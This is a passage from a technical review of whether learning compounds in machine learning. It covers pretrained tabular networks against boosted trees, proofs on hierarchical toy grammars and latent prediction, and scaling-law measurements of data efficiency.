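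Adding trees helps only if the target breaks down into simpler parts, which parity does not. The parity of 20 bits has zero correlation with any sum of trees less than 20 questions deep. Boosted trees have nevertheless done well on some problems designed to require deep networks. *Boosted Decision Trees for Deep Learning*, a post on the machine-learning blog hunch.net, describes a result by Ping Li in which boosted trees beat deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network, at recognising handwritten digits that had been altered to make the task harder. The post argues that boosted trees therefore count as deep learning. That stretches the term, but the result shows that we can infer little about large ensembles of trees from a theorem about single trees.

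Boosted trees became the standard method for tabular data, such as medical records or loan files. Each column in such data already has a meaning, so a learner has less to gain from inventing its own features. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) still uses CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, as a strong baseline because it works very well without tuning.

### Networks that have seen other tables

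The main weakness of boosted trees as a test of compounding is that they start from scratch on every dataset. Training on a thousand hospital tables doesn't help them with the next one. In 2025 and 2026, networks trained on many other tables overtook boosted trees.

*TabFM* (Kong, Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network from Google Research, with about 400 million adjustable weights. Its training data consisted entirely of artificial tables, which a program generated from random networks of causes and effects. For a new problem, the network receives the training rows with their answers, along with the rows to predict. It makes its predictions in a single pass without changing its weights, so in effect it has learned a general method for learning from tables.

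They tested it on TabArena, a public set of 51 datasets introduced in 2025. The ratings work as they do in chess, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points means winning about 91%.

| Method | Rating on 38 classification datasets | Rating on 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM with features written by a language model | 1,941 | 2,392 |
| TabFM | 1,769 | 2,055 |
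| AutoGluon 1.5, which combines many kinds of model | 1,670 | 1,851 |
| TabPFN-3, another pretrained network | 1,642 | 1,867 |
| RealMLP, a tuned neural network, in 12th place | 1,437 | 1,623 |
| Random forest with default settings | 1,000 | 1,000 |

No boosted-tree method made the top 12 in either group, although the comparison included tuned ones. Based on the ratings, TabFM would beat the best boosted-tree method at least 87% of the time on classification and at least 92% on regression. Its lead is less dramatic when measured by error: its typical error was 18% below that of the twelfth-placed method on classification and only 4% below it on regression.

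*TabPFN-3* (2026), by the company Prior Labs, traces how quickly this happened. TabPFN's second version beat tuned boosted trees on standard tests with up to 10,000 rows, and version 2.5 extended the range to 100,000. TabPFN-3 won about 80% of its comparisons on TabArena against boosted trees that were tuned and combined. On 13 further datasets with 100,000 to a million rows, it also did better overall than boosted trees tuned for eight hours.

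The advantage seems to be largest where data are scarce, as one would expect if it comes from earlier learning. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) finds that TabPFN-3's relative gain over CatBoost shrinks as datasets grow. The larger datasets also differed in other ways, but an experiment that varied only the number of rows within each dataset gave a similar result. With enough loans to train on, a boosted tree can learn much of what the network had already learned in pretraining.

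*Adapting Linear-Time Architectures* estimates that the leading networks of this kind got that head start by training on between 40 billion and more than 100 billion rows. A bank with 5,000 loans can use a network that someone else has already trained. These results are strong evidence that learning from some tables can make learning from others easier. They aren't yet evidence of compounding, because the network's weights stay fixed and it learns no more readily from its hundredth real table than from its first.

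The top entry in the table adds another kind of knowledge. A language model looked at each dataset, wrote programs to transform it, and kept those that worked best in tests on the training data. This reduced the error on 41 of the 51 datasets. The median reduction was 2.14% when the final program changed the data itself, compared with 0.27% when it changed only other settings. On a dataset about the noise of aircraft wings, the language model added the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from speed, size and the properties of the air. A decision tree could use that column too, and would need far fewer leaves with it, but a program that only tests one existing column at a time cannot create it.

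## Proofs that learned features can make later learning cheaper

A deep network, unlike a decision tree, can build the features it needs, and each feature helps with every input in which it occurs. Suppose a program must read handwritten five-letter words, and each letter has 50 common shapes. A single word can then appear in 50^5, or about 312 million, ways, far too many to learn one by one. A program that recognises letters has only 26 × 50 = 1,300 shapes to learn, and every word with an "e" helps it read other words with an "e". Once it has learned the letters, it needs only the spelling of a new word to read it.

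Learning the letters is difficult because nobody labels them. The learner sees whole words and has to discover that they have parts and which shapes are interchangeable. Several recent proofs establish when a learner can do this and how many examples it needs. Some concern gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

### Targets with intermediate steps

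Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, ask why networks learn some complicated targets easily and others hardly at all. As in the examples for decision trees, each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Compare the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

with the lone product x₁x₂x₃. The sum is easier to learn, even though it contains the product. A network can improve its predictions by using x₁ alone. Once it has x₁, multiplying by x₂ brings a further improvement, and multiplying the result by x₃ completes the target. The lone product offers no such partial progress.

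A target has the staircase property if, for every product in it with two or more factors, removing some factor gives another product in the target. Its non-zero coefficients must also have sizes between 1/M and M for some number M. Abbe and colleagues prove that a network trained one layer at a time, with a form of gradient descent, can learn such targets. The number of examples and the computing time grow only as a polynomial in the number of features, the number of terms and M. The network's wiring and starting weights follow the same random pattern throughout each layer, so they don't encode the target in advance.

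A long product on its own is hard to learn because gradient descent needs something that correlates with the target. As with the two-feature product that greedy trees fail to learn, x₁ alone has no correlation with x₁x₂x₃, and neither does x₁x₂ or any other product except x₁x₂x₃ itself. There are about 30 million possible products of 10 features chosen from 30. If a network computes some feature, scaled so that its average square is 1, the feature's squared correlations with all these products add up to at most 1, so its correlation with a typical one is at most about 1/5,500. The random error in an average over n examples is about 1/√n, so the network needs around 30 million examples to distinguish such a weak correlation from noise.

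With a ten-step staircase, a network that has learned x₁x₂x₃ has only 27 candidates for the next factor. Over all ten steps it has 255 candidates to consider, compared with 30 million for the lone product. The equation-solving method that works for parity could find the lone product from a few dozen examples, so the difficulty comes from how gradient descent searches, not from a lack of information.

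Abbe and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on both targets, with 30 features and products of up to 10 of them. It learned the staircase almost perfectly, with shorter terms first, but made no real progress on the lone product. The network computes x₁x₂ once and can use it for all inputs, whereas a greedy tree has to relearn the staircase in every branch.

However, the target itself rewards each intermediate step, which gives the learner a lot of help. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks can't learn a long staircase if too many of its lower steps are missing.

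### A grammar with hidden levels

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, study a case in which the learner never sees the intermediate steps. Their Random Hierarchy Model is a toy grammar with L hidden levels above a row of visible tokens, and v symbols at each level. Each hidden symbol has m rules, each replacing it with a specific sequence of s symbols from the level below. The rules are random, except that no two symbols share a replacement, so each permitted sequence of s symbols has only one possible parent.

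For example, with s = 3, the symbol a might have the rules a → 000 and a → 101, and the symbol α above it might have the rules α → aab and α → aba. To generate a string from α, the program picks one of its two rules, say α → aab. It then replaces each a with 000 or 101, and b with one of b's triples. The learner receives only the final nine digits. The triples 000 and 101 are synonyms, because swapping one for the other doesn't change any of the symbols above them.

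With m = v = 10, s = 3 and L = 6, each string has 729 tokens, and the grammar can produce about 10^365 different strings. It has only 600 rules, 100 for each hidden level. A learner that finds the rules can therefore handle strings unlike any it has seen.

A learner can find synonyms without ever seeing a hidden symbol, because synonyms appear in the same surroundings. The rest of the string depends on 000 or 101 only through their parent a, so both appear with the same labels and neighbours equally often. The learner can therefore replace both with one new symbol. Replacing every group of synonyms this way shortens the string from nine symbols to three, and the learner can then look for synonyms among the new symbols.

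### Learning the grammar from labels

Suppose the learner has to predict the top symbol, which serves as the label. Cagnetta and colleagues found that two-layer networks needed a fixed fraction of all possible strings, which amounts to learning case by case. Their experiments used s = 2 and m = v, which gives m^(s^L) possible strings. Researchers conjecture that shallow learners in general need about that many examples, which is 10^16 for m = 10 and four levels.

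Deep networks needed far fewer. With n_c possible labels, the number was close to

n_c · m^L

Comparing signal with noise explains this formula. The path from a given label down to a given position in the string involves L choices of rule, which makes m^L combinations, spread over the mv permitted groups. Each group gets m^L/(mv) combinations on average, and chance makes the counts vary by about the square root of that average. With m = v = 10 and L = 6, a group's frequency under one label typically differs from the average by only 1%. In P training examples, a given group appears with a given label about P/(n_c·mv) times, so the measured frequency has a relative sampling error of about the square root of n_c·mv/P. The difference between labels exceeds this error when P passes about n_c·m^L. Later papers usually leave out n_c.

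Cagnetta and colleagues also found that depth alone was not enough. Deep networks trained in a "lazy" mode, in which the features hardly change, did as badly as shallow ones. To test the successful networks, they swapped groups of tokens in the input for synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed. Layers from the second up stopped responding to these swaps at the same amount of training data that the network needed to learn the task. This is good evidence that the networks succeeded by learning which groups were interchangeable.

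Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the grammar from about m^L examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly. They train the network from the bottom up. Each layer learns to predict the label from a single group of symbols at its own level, and its output becomes the input to the next layer. The proof covers only deep networks, so the claim about shallow learners is still a conjecture.

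Knowledge compounds in this proof because learning each layer reduces the number of examples needed for the next. The bottom layer is furthest from the label and needs about m^L examples. Once it has learned its synonyms, the remaining problem has one level fewer, so the next layer needs only about m^(L−1). With m = 10, each layer needs a tenth as many examples as the one below it, and the bottom layer accounts for 90% of the total. But the learner has to start with the bottom layer, when it knows nothing, and each level added to the grammar multiplies the number of examples that layer needs by ten.

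Ren and colleagues also give three general conditions for this way of training to work, which they present as sufficient but not necessary. First, the label must correlate with the low-level parts, which it does not when the target is a single long product. Second, a lower layer must be able to learn from that correlation without wrongly fitting the parts of the target that belong to higher layers. Third, fitting that correlation must produce features that later layers can use.

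### Predicting tokens

Language models learn mostly without labels, by predicting tokens from their context. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) analyzes this kind of learning on the toy grammar. Tokens with the same parent are strongly correlated, but those whose nearest common ancestor is high in the tree are only weakly correlated, because each random choice of rule between them weakens the correlation. Each such choice also multiplies the number of examples needed to detect the correlation by m. If the only ancestor two tokens share is the top symbol, detecting their correlation takes about v·m^(2L−1) examples, which is a trillion for m = v = 10 and L = 6.

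A network can learn from far fewer examples by using what it has already learned. Once it has found the lower hidden symbols, it can relate a token to a hidden symbol elsewhere in the string instead of to another token, which removes the random choices on one side of the tree. Learning the symbols at hidden level ℓ then takes about v·m^(ℓ+2) examples. In the same grammar, that is 10,000 for level 1, 100,000 for level 2 and 100 million for level 5, the highest level below the top.

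This is bootstrapping with diminishing returns. The learned features bring the total down from a trillion to 100 million, but each new level still needs ten times as much data as the one before. Cagnetta and Wyart found the expected steps in the learning curves of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The error fell, levelled off, and fell again when there was enough data to learn the next level. On Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, the error stopped falling at a training-set size that depended on how much context the network could see. In natural text, as in the toy grammar, more data thus lets a network use more distant context.

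### Predicting one's own features

Even when a network knows the lower levels, token prediction still requires it to predict a token at the bottom of the tree. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) analyses latent prediction methods, in which a network instead predicts its own internal features (its *latents*) for a missing part of the input. Bootstrap Your Own Latent is an early method of this type.

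If the network has already learned the symbols at one level, it can predict a symbol at that level from a nearby group at the same level. Three rules connect the group to a symbol that has the same grandparent but a different parent. One leads from the group up to its parent, one joins the two parents, and one leads down to the symbol. This is true at every level, so the number of examples needed is always about v·m³.

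| What a deep network predicts | Strings needed | Cost of each level compared with the one below | L = 6 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label | m^L | a tenth | 1 million | 100 million |
| Missing tokens | v·m^(L+1) | ten times | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Its own features | v·m³ | the same | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The figures are for m = v = 10 and ignore constants. They require s to be at least 3. With s = 2, the 100 permitted pairs would be all the possible pairs, so every string would be equally likely and no part of a string would help to predict any other. Learning without labels can't identify the top symbol, but after that, about vm = 100 labelled examples are enough to identify it.

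Korchinski and colleagues prove the v·m³ result for a simple clustering algorithm. For every permitted group, the algorithm lists how often each of the v symbols appears at a fixed nearby position. The example has 100 permitted groups at each level but only 10 different lists, because synonyms (groups with the same parent) share a list. Lists for different parents differ by about 1/m. In P strings, each group appears about P/(vm) times, so its measured list is off by about the square root of vm/P. That error drops below 1/m when P reaches about v·m³, and the algorithm can then identify which groups are synonyms.

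The algorithm then gives each cluster of synonyms a new symbol and rewrites all the strings using these symbols. The rewritten strings come from a grammar of the same type with one fewer level, so the same calculation applies again. The algorithm can reuse the same strings at every level. The full bound contains a logarithm of L, but with a 1% risk of failure, going from six levels to eight raises the bound by less than 3%.

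This is the clearest case of compounding knowledge among the formal results. Each level takes no more strings to learn than the last, although finding it directly from tokens would take more and more. Detecting a relation between two tokens joined only at the top takes a trillion strings with six levels and 10,000 trillion with eight. The earlier levels therefore become more valuable as the learner adds new ones. Sunehag's running tally of ones and zeros had this pattern too, but its designer decided what to keep, whereas this learner has to find out what is worth keeping.

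However, the constant data requirement is a number of strings, and deeper grammars produce longer strings. With s = 3, a string has 729 tokens at six levels and 6,561 at eight, so the 10,000 strings contain about 7 million tokens at six levels and 66 million at eight. Measured in tokens, the unit that developers of language models use, the data requirement grows ninefold for latent prediction and 900-fold for token prediction. Latent prediction still has an enormous advantage, but the data it needs aren't constant in tokens.

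### Tests with networks

The theory predicts that the required number of strings is proportional to m^3. Korchinski and colleagues tested this by varying m and measuring how the number grew.

| Learner | Hidden levels | Measured α |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering algorithm | 5 | 3.1 ± 0.3 |
| Stack of small networks | 4 | 2.9 (+0.4, −0.3) |
| data2vec | 4 | 2.8 (+0.3, −0.4) |

The stack of small networks imitates the clustering algorithm. In each module, one part predicts nearby symbols and another groups similar predictions, and the groups become the input to the next module. The researchers trained such stacks on grammars with three to seven levels and found that the number of strings needed did not change with depth. The method also worked when each module learned only from its own errors, with no signal from the modules above. Korchinski and colleagues raise the still speculative possibility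 that the brain's sample efficiency comes from something similar, since a brain probably cannot send precise error signals through many layers.

The result for data2vec matters more for practice, because its designers built it for speech, images and text, not for this grammar. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and the teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The student receives a string with 15% of its tokens masked, while the teacher receives the whole string. The student predicts the teacher's internal activity at the masked positions. At first that activity reflects little more than the tokens, so the student learns the lowest hidden level. The teacher then gradually takes on the student's new features, which gives the student a more abstract target, and the process repeats at each level up the tree.

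The same network trained to predict masked tokens followed m⁵, as the theory predicts for four levels. When m rises from 3 to 7, m³ grows about 13-fold and m⁵ about 69-fold, so the two patterns are easy to distinguish. These runs used a new batch of strings at every step, so the amount of data rose with the amount of training. They test how the data and training needed grow with m, but not which method needs less data at a given size. The data2vec runs also all had four levels, so the direct evidence that depth makes no difference comes from the stacked networks.

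These results suggest that one network can build the whole hierarchy, and Korchinski and colleagues conclude that stacking several latent predictors is largely redundant. They acknowledge excellent reported results from some very recent designs that set explicit targets at several levels, so the question is still open.

### How far the assumptions hold

The toy grammar has a fixed tree in which every symbol has exactly s children, so the learner can cut a string into groups without working out where each one begins. Real sentences don't come with these boundaries marked. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) let each symbol have two or three children. The same tokens can then be grouped in several ways, and the learner has to decide between them.

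Deep networks could still learn to predict the label with variable trees, and the number of examples they needed remained polynomial in the typical sentence length. That number grew faster with depth, however. If two and three children are equally likely, each extra level multiplies it by 8 times the number of two-child rules per symbol, instead of by m. On grammars with three levels, a network with the possible group sizes built in needed much less data than a transformer, but the amount it needed grew in the same way. This result concerns learning from labels, and Korchinski and colleagues leave the extension of their own proof to variable trees for later work.

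None of these grammars allows recursion, in which a rule can lead back to the same symbol, as when an English clause contains another clause. Recursion might make learning easier, because one rule would apply at many depths. It could also make learning harder, because the learner couldn't treat the levels one at a time.

Random rules are another favourable assumption, because they almost always leave some correlation between a group of tokens and the rest of the string. Cagnetta and colleagues removed those correlations by choosing rules under which every group was equally common with every label. Deep networks then stayed close to guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. A hierarchical task can therefore be learned in stages only if its lower levels produce patterns that a learner can detect before it understands the higher ones.

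Natural data probably do have a hierarchy of parts. A theory based on the toy grammar predicts an abrupt change at one point as a diffusion model generates data, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) reports finding this change in models of both images and language. Cagnetta and colleagues also used their formula to estimate how many examples a network should need to learn a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With three levels and m between 5 and 15, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000, which is about what modern networks need. But nobody has measured m or L for photographs, and the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence.

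The proofs also assume clean data. Suppose 1% of the visible tokens are wrong, and any wrong symbol makes its parent wrong too. With s = 3, about 97% of the symbols would be right at level 1, 91% at level 2, 76% at level 3 and 44% at level 4. This calculation is pessimistic, because in the example grammar nine out of ten groups with a wrong token would break the rules, and a learner could notice that. Still, mistakes can spread when a learner builds on its own conclusions, as happened with NELL and Internet cookies.

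Real language poses a further problem for latent prediction. When several continuations are possible, a network that must give a single prediction usually minimizes its measured error by predicting their average. After "she kept the money in a", the average of the features for "bank", "drawer" and "sock" may not describe anything. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that this averaging blurs the representations and can eventually make them all collapse into one.

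The clustering proof avoids the problem because it gives every symbol its own coordinate, so an average is a list of probabilities. For data2vec, Korchinski and colleagues have to assume that the teacher's features distinguish different lists. They could read the hidden symbols from those features on the toy grammar, but text has far more alternatives. However, latent prediction can leave out unpredictable details. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), which studies networks that predict the results of actions, reports that latent prediction still worked well when observations contained such details. It also finds that more features can preserve more useful information but take more data to learn.

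The most important assumption for compounding is that each level is as easy to learn as the last. Cagnetta and colleagues defined the grammar with the same v and m at every level, so the constant amount of data needed per level depends on that choice as well as on how the learner works. If m rose by 10% from each level to the next, the data needed would rise by about 33% per level. If m doubled each time, the data needed would rise eightfold per level, and latent prediction would have diminishing returns too. Whether the deeper regularities of language or science have more variants than the shallow ones has to be settled empirically, not by these proofs.

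The grammar also has a finite number of levels, so once a learner has found the last hidden one below the top, further strings contain nothing new. Korchinski and colleagues warn that data2vec's features may then collapse, because the teacher provides nothing the student hasn't already learned.

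## How deep networks improve as data grows

The designers of a toy grammar decide how hard each new level is to learn, but for real text, speech and images, researchers have to measure how much more data helps. The prediction error of deep networks also falls as a power law in the amount of training data, usually with a small exponent, so each additional example tends to reduce error by less than the one before.

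### Exponents from 2017 to 2022

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* measured learning curves for six network designs in four fields. For German-to-English translation, the exponent was 0.128 when the network grew with the data, so halving the error takes about 225 times the data. Networks of fixed size had larger exponents, 0.30 and 0.36, but their curves levelled off as the networks ran out of capacity.

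The usual measure of a language model's error is its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095. Doubling the data cut the loss by about 6%, and halving the loss would take about 1,500 times as much data. The loss also fell as a power law in the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), with an exponent of 0.076, and in computation, with an exponent of 0.050. Larger networks needed fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

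Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger networks, growing the network 5.5-fold and the data only 1.8-fold for a tenfold increase in computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. They traced much of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which understated how well short runs could do. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which had used the same computation to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

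Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula for the loss L of a network with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is from limited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the coloured points in a published graph and found that the original constants fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β had worsened the fit. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the new constants agree with the 20 that Chinchilla used.

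| | Published constants | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Data needed to halve the data term | 12 times | 7 times |
| Most data that a larger network can save | 8.5-fold | 7.1-fold |

With the re-estimated constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible and the size and data terms contribute roughly 0.08 each. Doubling its data would cut the data term by 22% but the total loss by less than 1%. Halving both terms would take about 49 times the computation, with nearly equal proportional increases in network size and training text. The exponents in this fit are larger than Kaplan's partly because his formula has no irreducible term, so his exponents describe the whole loss and not just the reducible part.

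The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

### What an infinitely large network would save

If larger networks need less data, a large enough one might be able to learn from very little. The last row of the table shows whether it could.

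Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a network that is 1% larger must be trained on 1% fewer tokens. The size term then falls by α% and the data term rises by β%. At the best split, these changes cancel, so the size term is β/α times the data term, and the reducible loss is (1 + β/α) times the data term.

An infinitely large network has no size term, so its data term can grow by that factor before the loss gets any worse. The data can then shrink by a factor of

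(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This factor is about 8.5 with the published constants and 7.1 with the re-estimate. Reaching Chinchilla's loss would still take about 200 billion tokens. The factor is the same for every compute-optimal model, and it is much smaller than the gap between models and people, which Patel puts at close to a million-fold.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact constants. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by raising or lowering every model's parameter count by up to 40 million, nearly as many parameters as the smallest model had. α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, which would put the saving between about 5-fold and 17-fold.

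The formula is a weaker part of the calculation. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it did badly only on the five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and an infinitely large network would have a far lower ratio. Those runs had unusually high losses, so the true saving from size alone may be smaller than the formula implies. Developers who were short of data would also train on it repeatedly, and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, argue that a formula with separate, added terms for size and data is wrong for that case. The calculation is good evidence that enlarging today's networks won't bring them to human sample efficiency, but it doesn't limit what a different training method could do.

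### Reading the same text again

Hoffmann's formula assumes that a network sees each token once. As developers run short of new text, they train for several epochs, or passes through the same data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the standard finding from 2023 that training for about four epochs works almost as well as training on new text, and that useful gains continue to about 16 epochs and end at 40. The law fitted to those results replaces the number of tokens with an "effective" number. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), each further repetition adds exponentially less to that number, which has a fixed ceiling.

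The most detailed recent measurements come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, and compared each run with models of the same size that saw new text throughout. If a repeated run does as well as one on U_eq new tokens, the average value of a repeated token is

(U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where U is the number of different tokens and D is the total including repeats. A value of 1 means that repeats are as good as new text, and 0 means that they are worthless.

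In a second epoch, the value was between 0.87 and 1.02. It then fell, and fastest for models that had seen little text for their size. With five tokens per parameter, eight epochs brought it to zero or below, while with 300 it was still about 0.65. The average value reached one half after roughly

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, which is between five and six at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

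Repeating text can also make a model worse. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass through the same text. No law based on effective data can represent this, so they add a penalty that grows almost in proportion to (R − 1)·N/U, where R is the number of epochs, N here counts every parameter, and U is the supply of different text. Doubling the size of the network therefore roughly doubles the penalty, and doubling the supply of different text roughly halves it.

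With a fixed set of text, progress eventually stops. For 500 million different tokens, the lowest loss under the fitted laws is at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that, using more computation for a larger model or more epochs makes the model worse. With a billion tokens, the best size rises to 297 million parameters, but the best number of epochs hardly changes. These models are very small, and Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so a recipe that better prevents memorisation could move the limit. Training on one portion of the text several times before moving to the next also gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats out.

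New documents may also repeat what a model has already learned. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the changes that a document and its translation would make to a network's weights. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated documents, but in stronger models they were much closer. A capable model gets less from the translation because it already understands the original. They also searched 192 million web documents already filtered for duplicates. As the collection grew, the similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour rose slowly and predictably at first, then much faster at the largest sizes. Earlier learning thus diminishes the returns from new data, though the learner loses little if it already knows the repeated material.

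### Why the curve is a power law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer one explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assume that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, such as knowing a fact or a method of adding numbers, and that the network either has or lacks each one. They rank these skills from most to least often needed in text, and assume that the frequency of skill number k is proportional to k^(−(1+a)).

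A network with the n commonest skills still fails whenever it needs one of the others, which happens in proportion to n^(−a). If every skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, D examples are enough for about the first D^(1/(1+a)) skills. The reducible error is then proportional to

D^(−a/(1+a))

If a = 1, the hundredth skill is 100 times rarer than the tenth. Going from ten skills to a hundred takes 100 times the data and cuts the remaining error about tenfold, so the scaling exponent is 0.5.

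This resembles Novikov's long tail of rare situations, since the later skills come up less often but are no harder to learn. A teacher who supplied the rare examples could avoid much of the slowdown.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 small parity problems, each rarer than the last, and showed that the mechanism can work. The networks learned each problem fairly suddenly, but their average error followed a smooth power law. The pattern is less clear in language models, where predictions of a typical token improve at several model sizes instead of all at once. This would mean that most predictions draw on many skills.

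The measured exponents are also a problem for this account. It predicts a data exponent of α/(1 + α), where α is the exponent for parameters, so the data exponent should always be the smaller of the two. Hoffmann's published constants roughly fit this formula, with a predicted data exponent of 0.25 and a measured one of 0.28. The re-estimated constants don't fit (0.26 predicted, 0.37 measured), and neither do Kaplan's. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that if the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k, the model predicts no improvement with scale, contrary to what researchers observe.

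*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts by measuring two properties of text. The next token becomes easier to predict with more context, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^(−g), where n is the number of preceding tokens. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−c).

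A network can use a distant token only if it can distinguish this correlation from chance. In P tokens of training text, the chance variation is about 1/√P, so the usable context reaches back about P^(1/(2c)) tokens. If the network quickly learns to make good use of everything within that range, its reducible loss is proportional to

P^(−g/(2c))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, g is 0.325 and c is 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Doubling the data extends the usable context by about 48% and cuts the reducible loss by 12%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, and halving the reducible loss would take about 136 times the data.

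The measured learning curves of transformers agreed with both predictions, with no constants adjusted to fit. The test isn't fully independent, though, because the researchers had to estimate g from the losses of trained networks. Several kinds of network, including some that aren't transformers, gave similar values of g. The experiments reached only a few tens of tokens of usable context, while current models have contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. In the Wikipedia articles, correlations already fall at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent could change as the data grow.

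The two accounts may apply to different tasks. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies the Random Hierarchy Model, the toy grammar described earlier, with some rules made much more frequent than others. When networks had to predict the label, the rule frequencies determined the exponent, as in the account based on skills. When they had to predict the next token, the grammar's hierarchy determined the exponent, and the frequencies changed only the details of the curve. Language models predict tokens, so this result favours the account based on the structure of text. Neither account can explain every power law, though, because *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports one in networks trained on random walks through graphs, where the data had no obvious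 power law.

### Moving to a better curve

In all these results, the training method stays the same and only the amount of data, parameters or computation changes, which moves the loss along a single curve. A better method or better data can lower the whole curve. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, improved designs lowered the curve but did not change its exponent, as one would expect if the exponent comes mainly from the text. Returns on the new curve diminish at the same rate as before, but each loss can be reached with less data, fewer parameters or less computation.

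Small shifts can greatly reduce the data needed. With the re-estimated β, a method that reduces B by 10% needs about 25% less data for the same data term, and one that halves B needs about 85% less. Xu and colleagues measured one such shift by hiding random parts of the input during training, which made it harder for the network to memorise repeated text. They estimated that this had the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

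The research group Epoch AI tracks overall progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Models without this ability have gained 6 points a year. The first reasoning model in the series, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored about 137, and *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 gives a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

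This progress came from both better software and more computation, on which developers spent far more. Epoch AI tries to separate the two by comparing each model's score with the computation used to train it and attributing the remaining gains to better software. A point on such an index doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, so a steady gain of 14 points a year doesn't show that returns are constant in any absolute sense. The change of pace is more informative, but Epoch AI warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

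*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling, by about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than the average, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Estimates vary widely with the test and the score level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.2-fold on another. These are costs of running a model, which also depend on hardware and prices, so they don't show that training needs 13 times less data each year.

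Better data may account for much of the shift. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that models have improved mainly because companies train them on more and better examples, and doubts that sample efficiency has improved much. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of making data, since the model produces many attempts and learns from those a verifier accepts. His main evidence is that open models follow the best closed ones within months. The developers of open models can copy good data by collecting a leading model's answers, but can't see its training methods.

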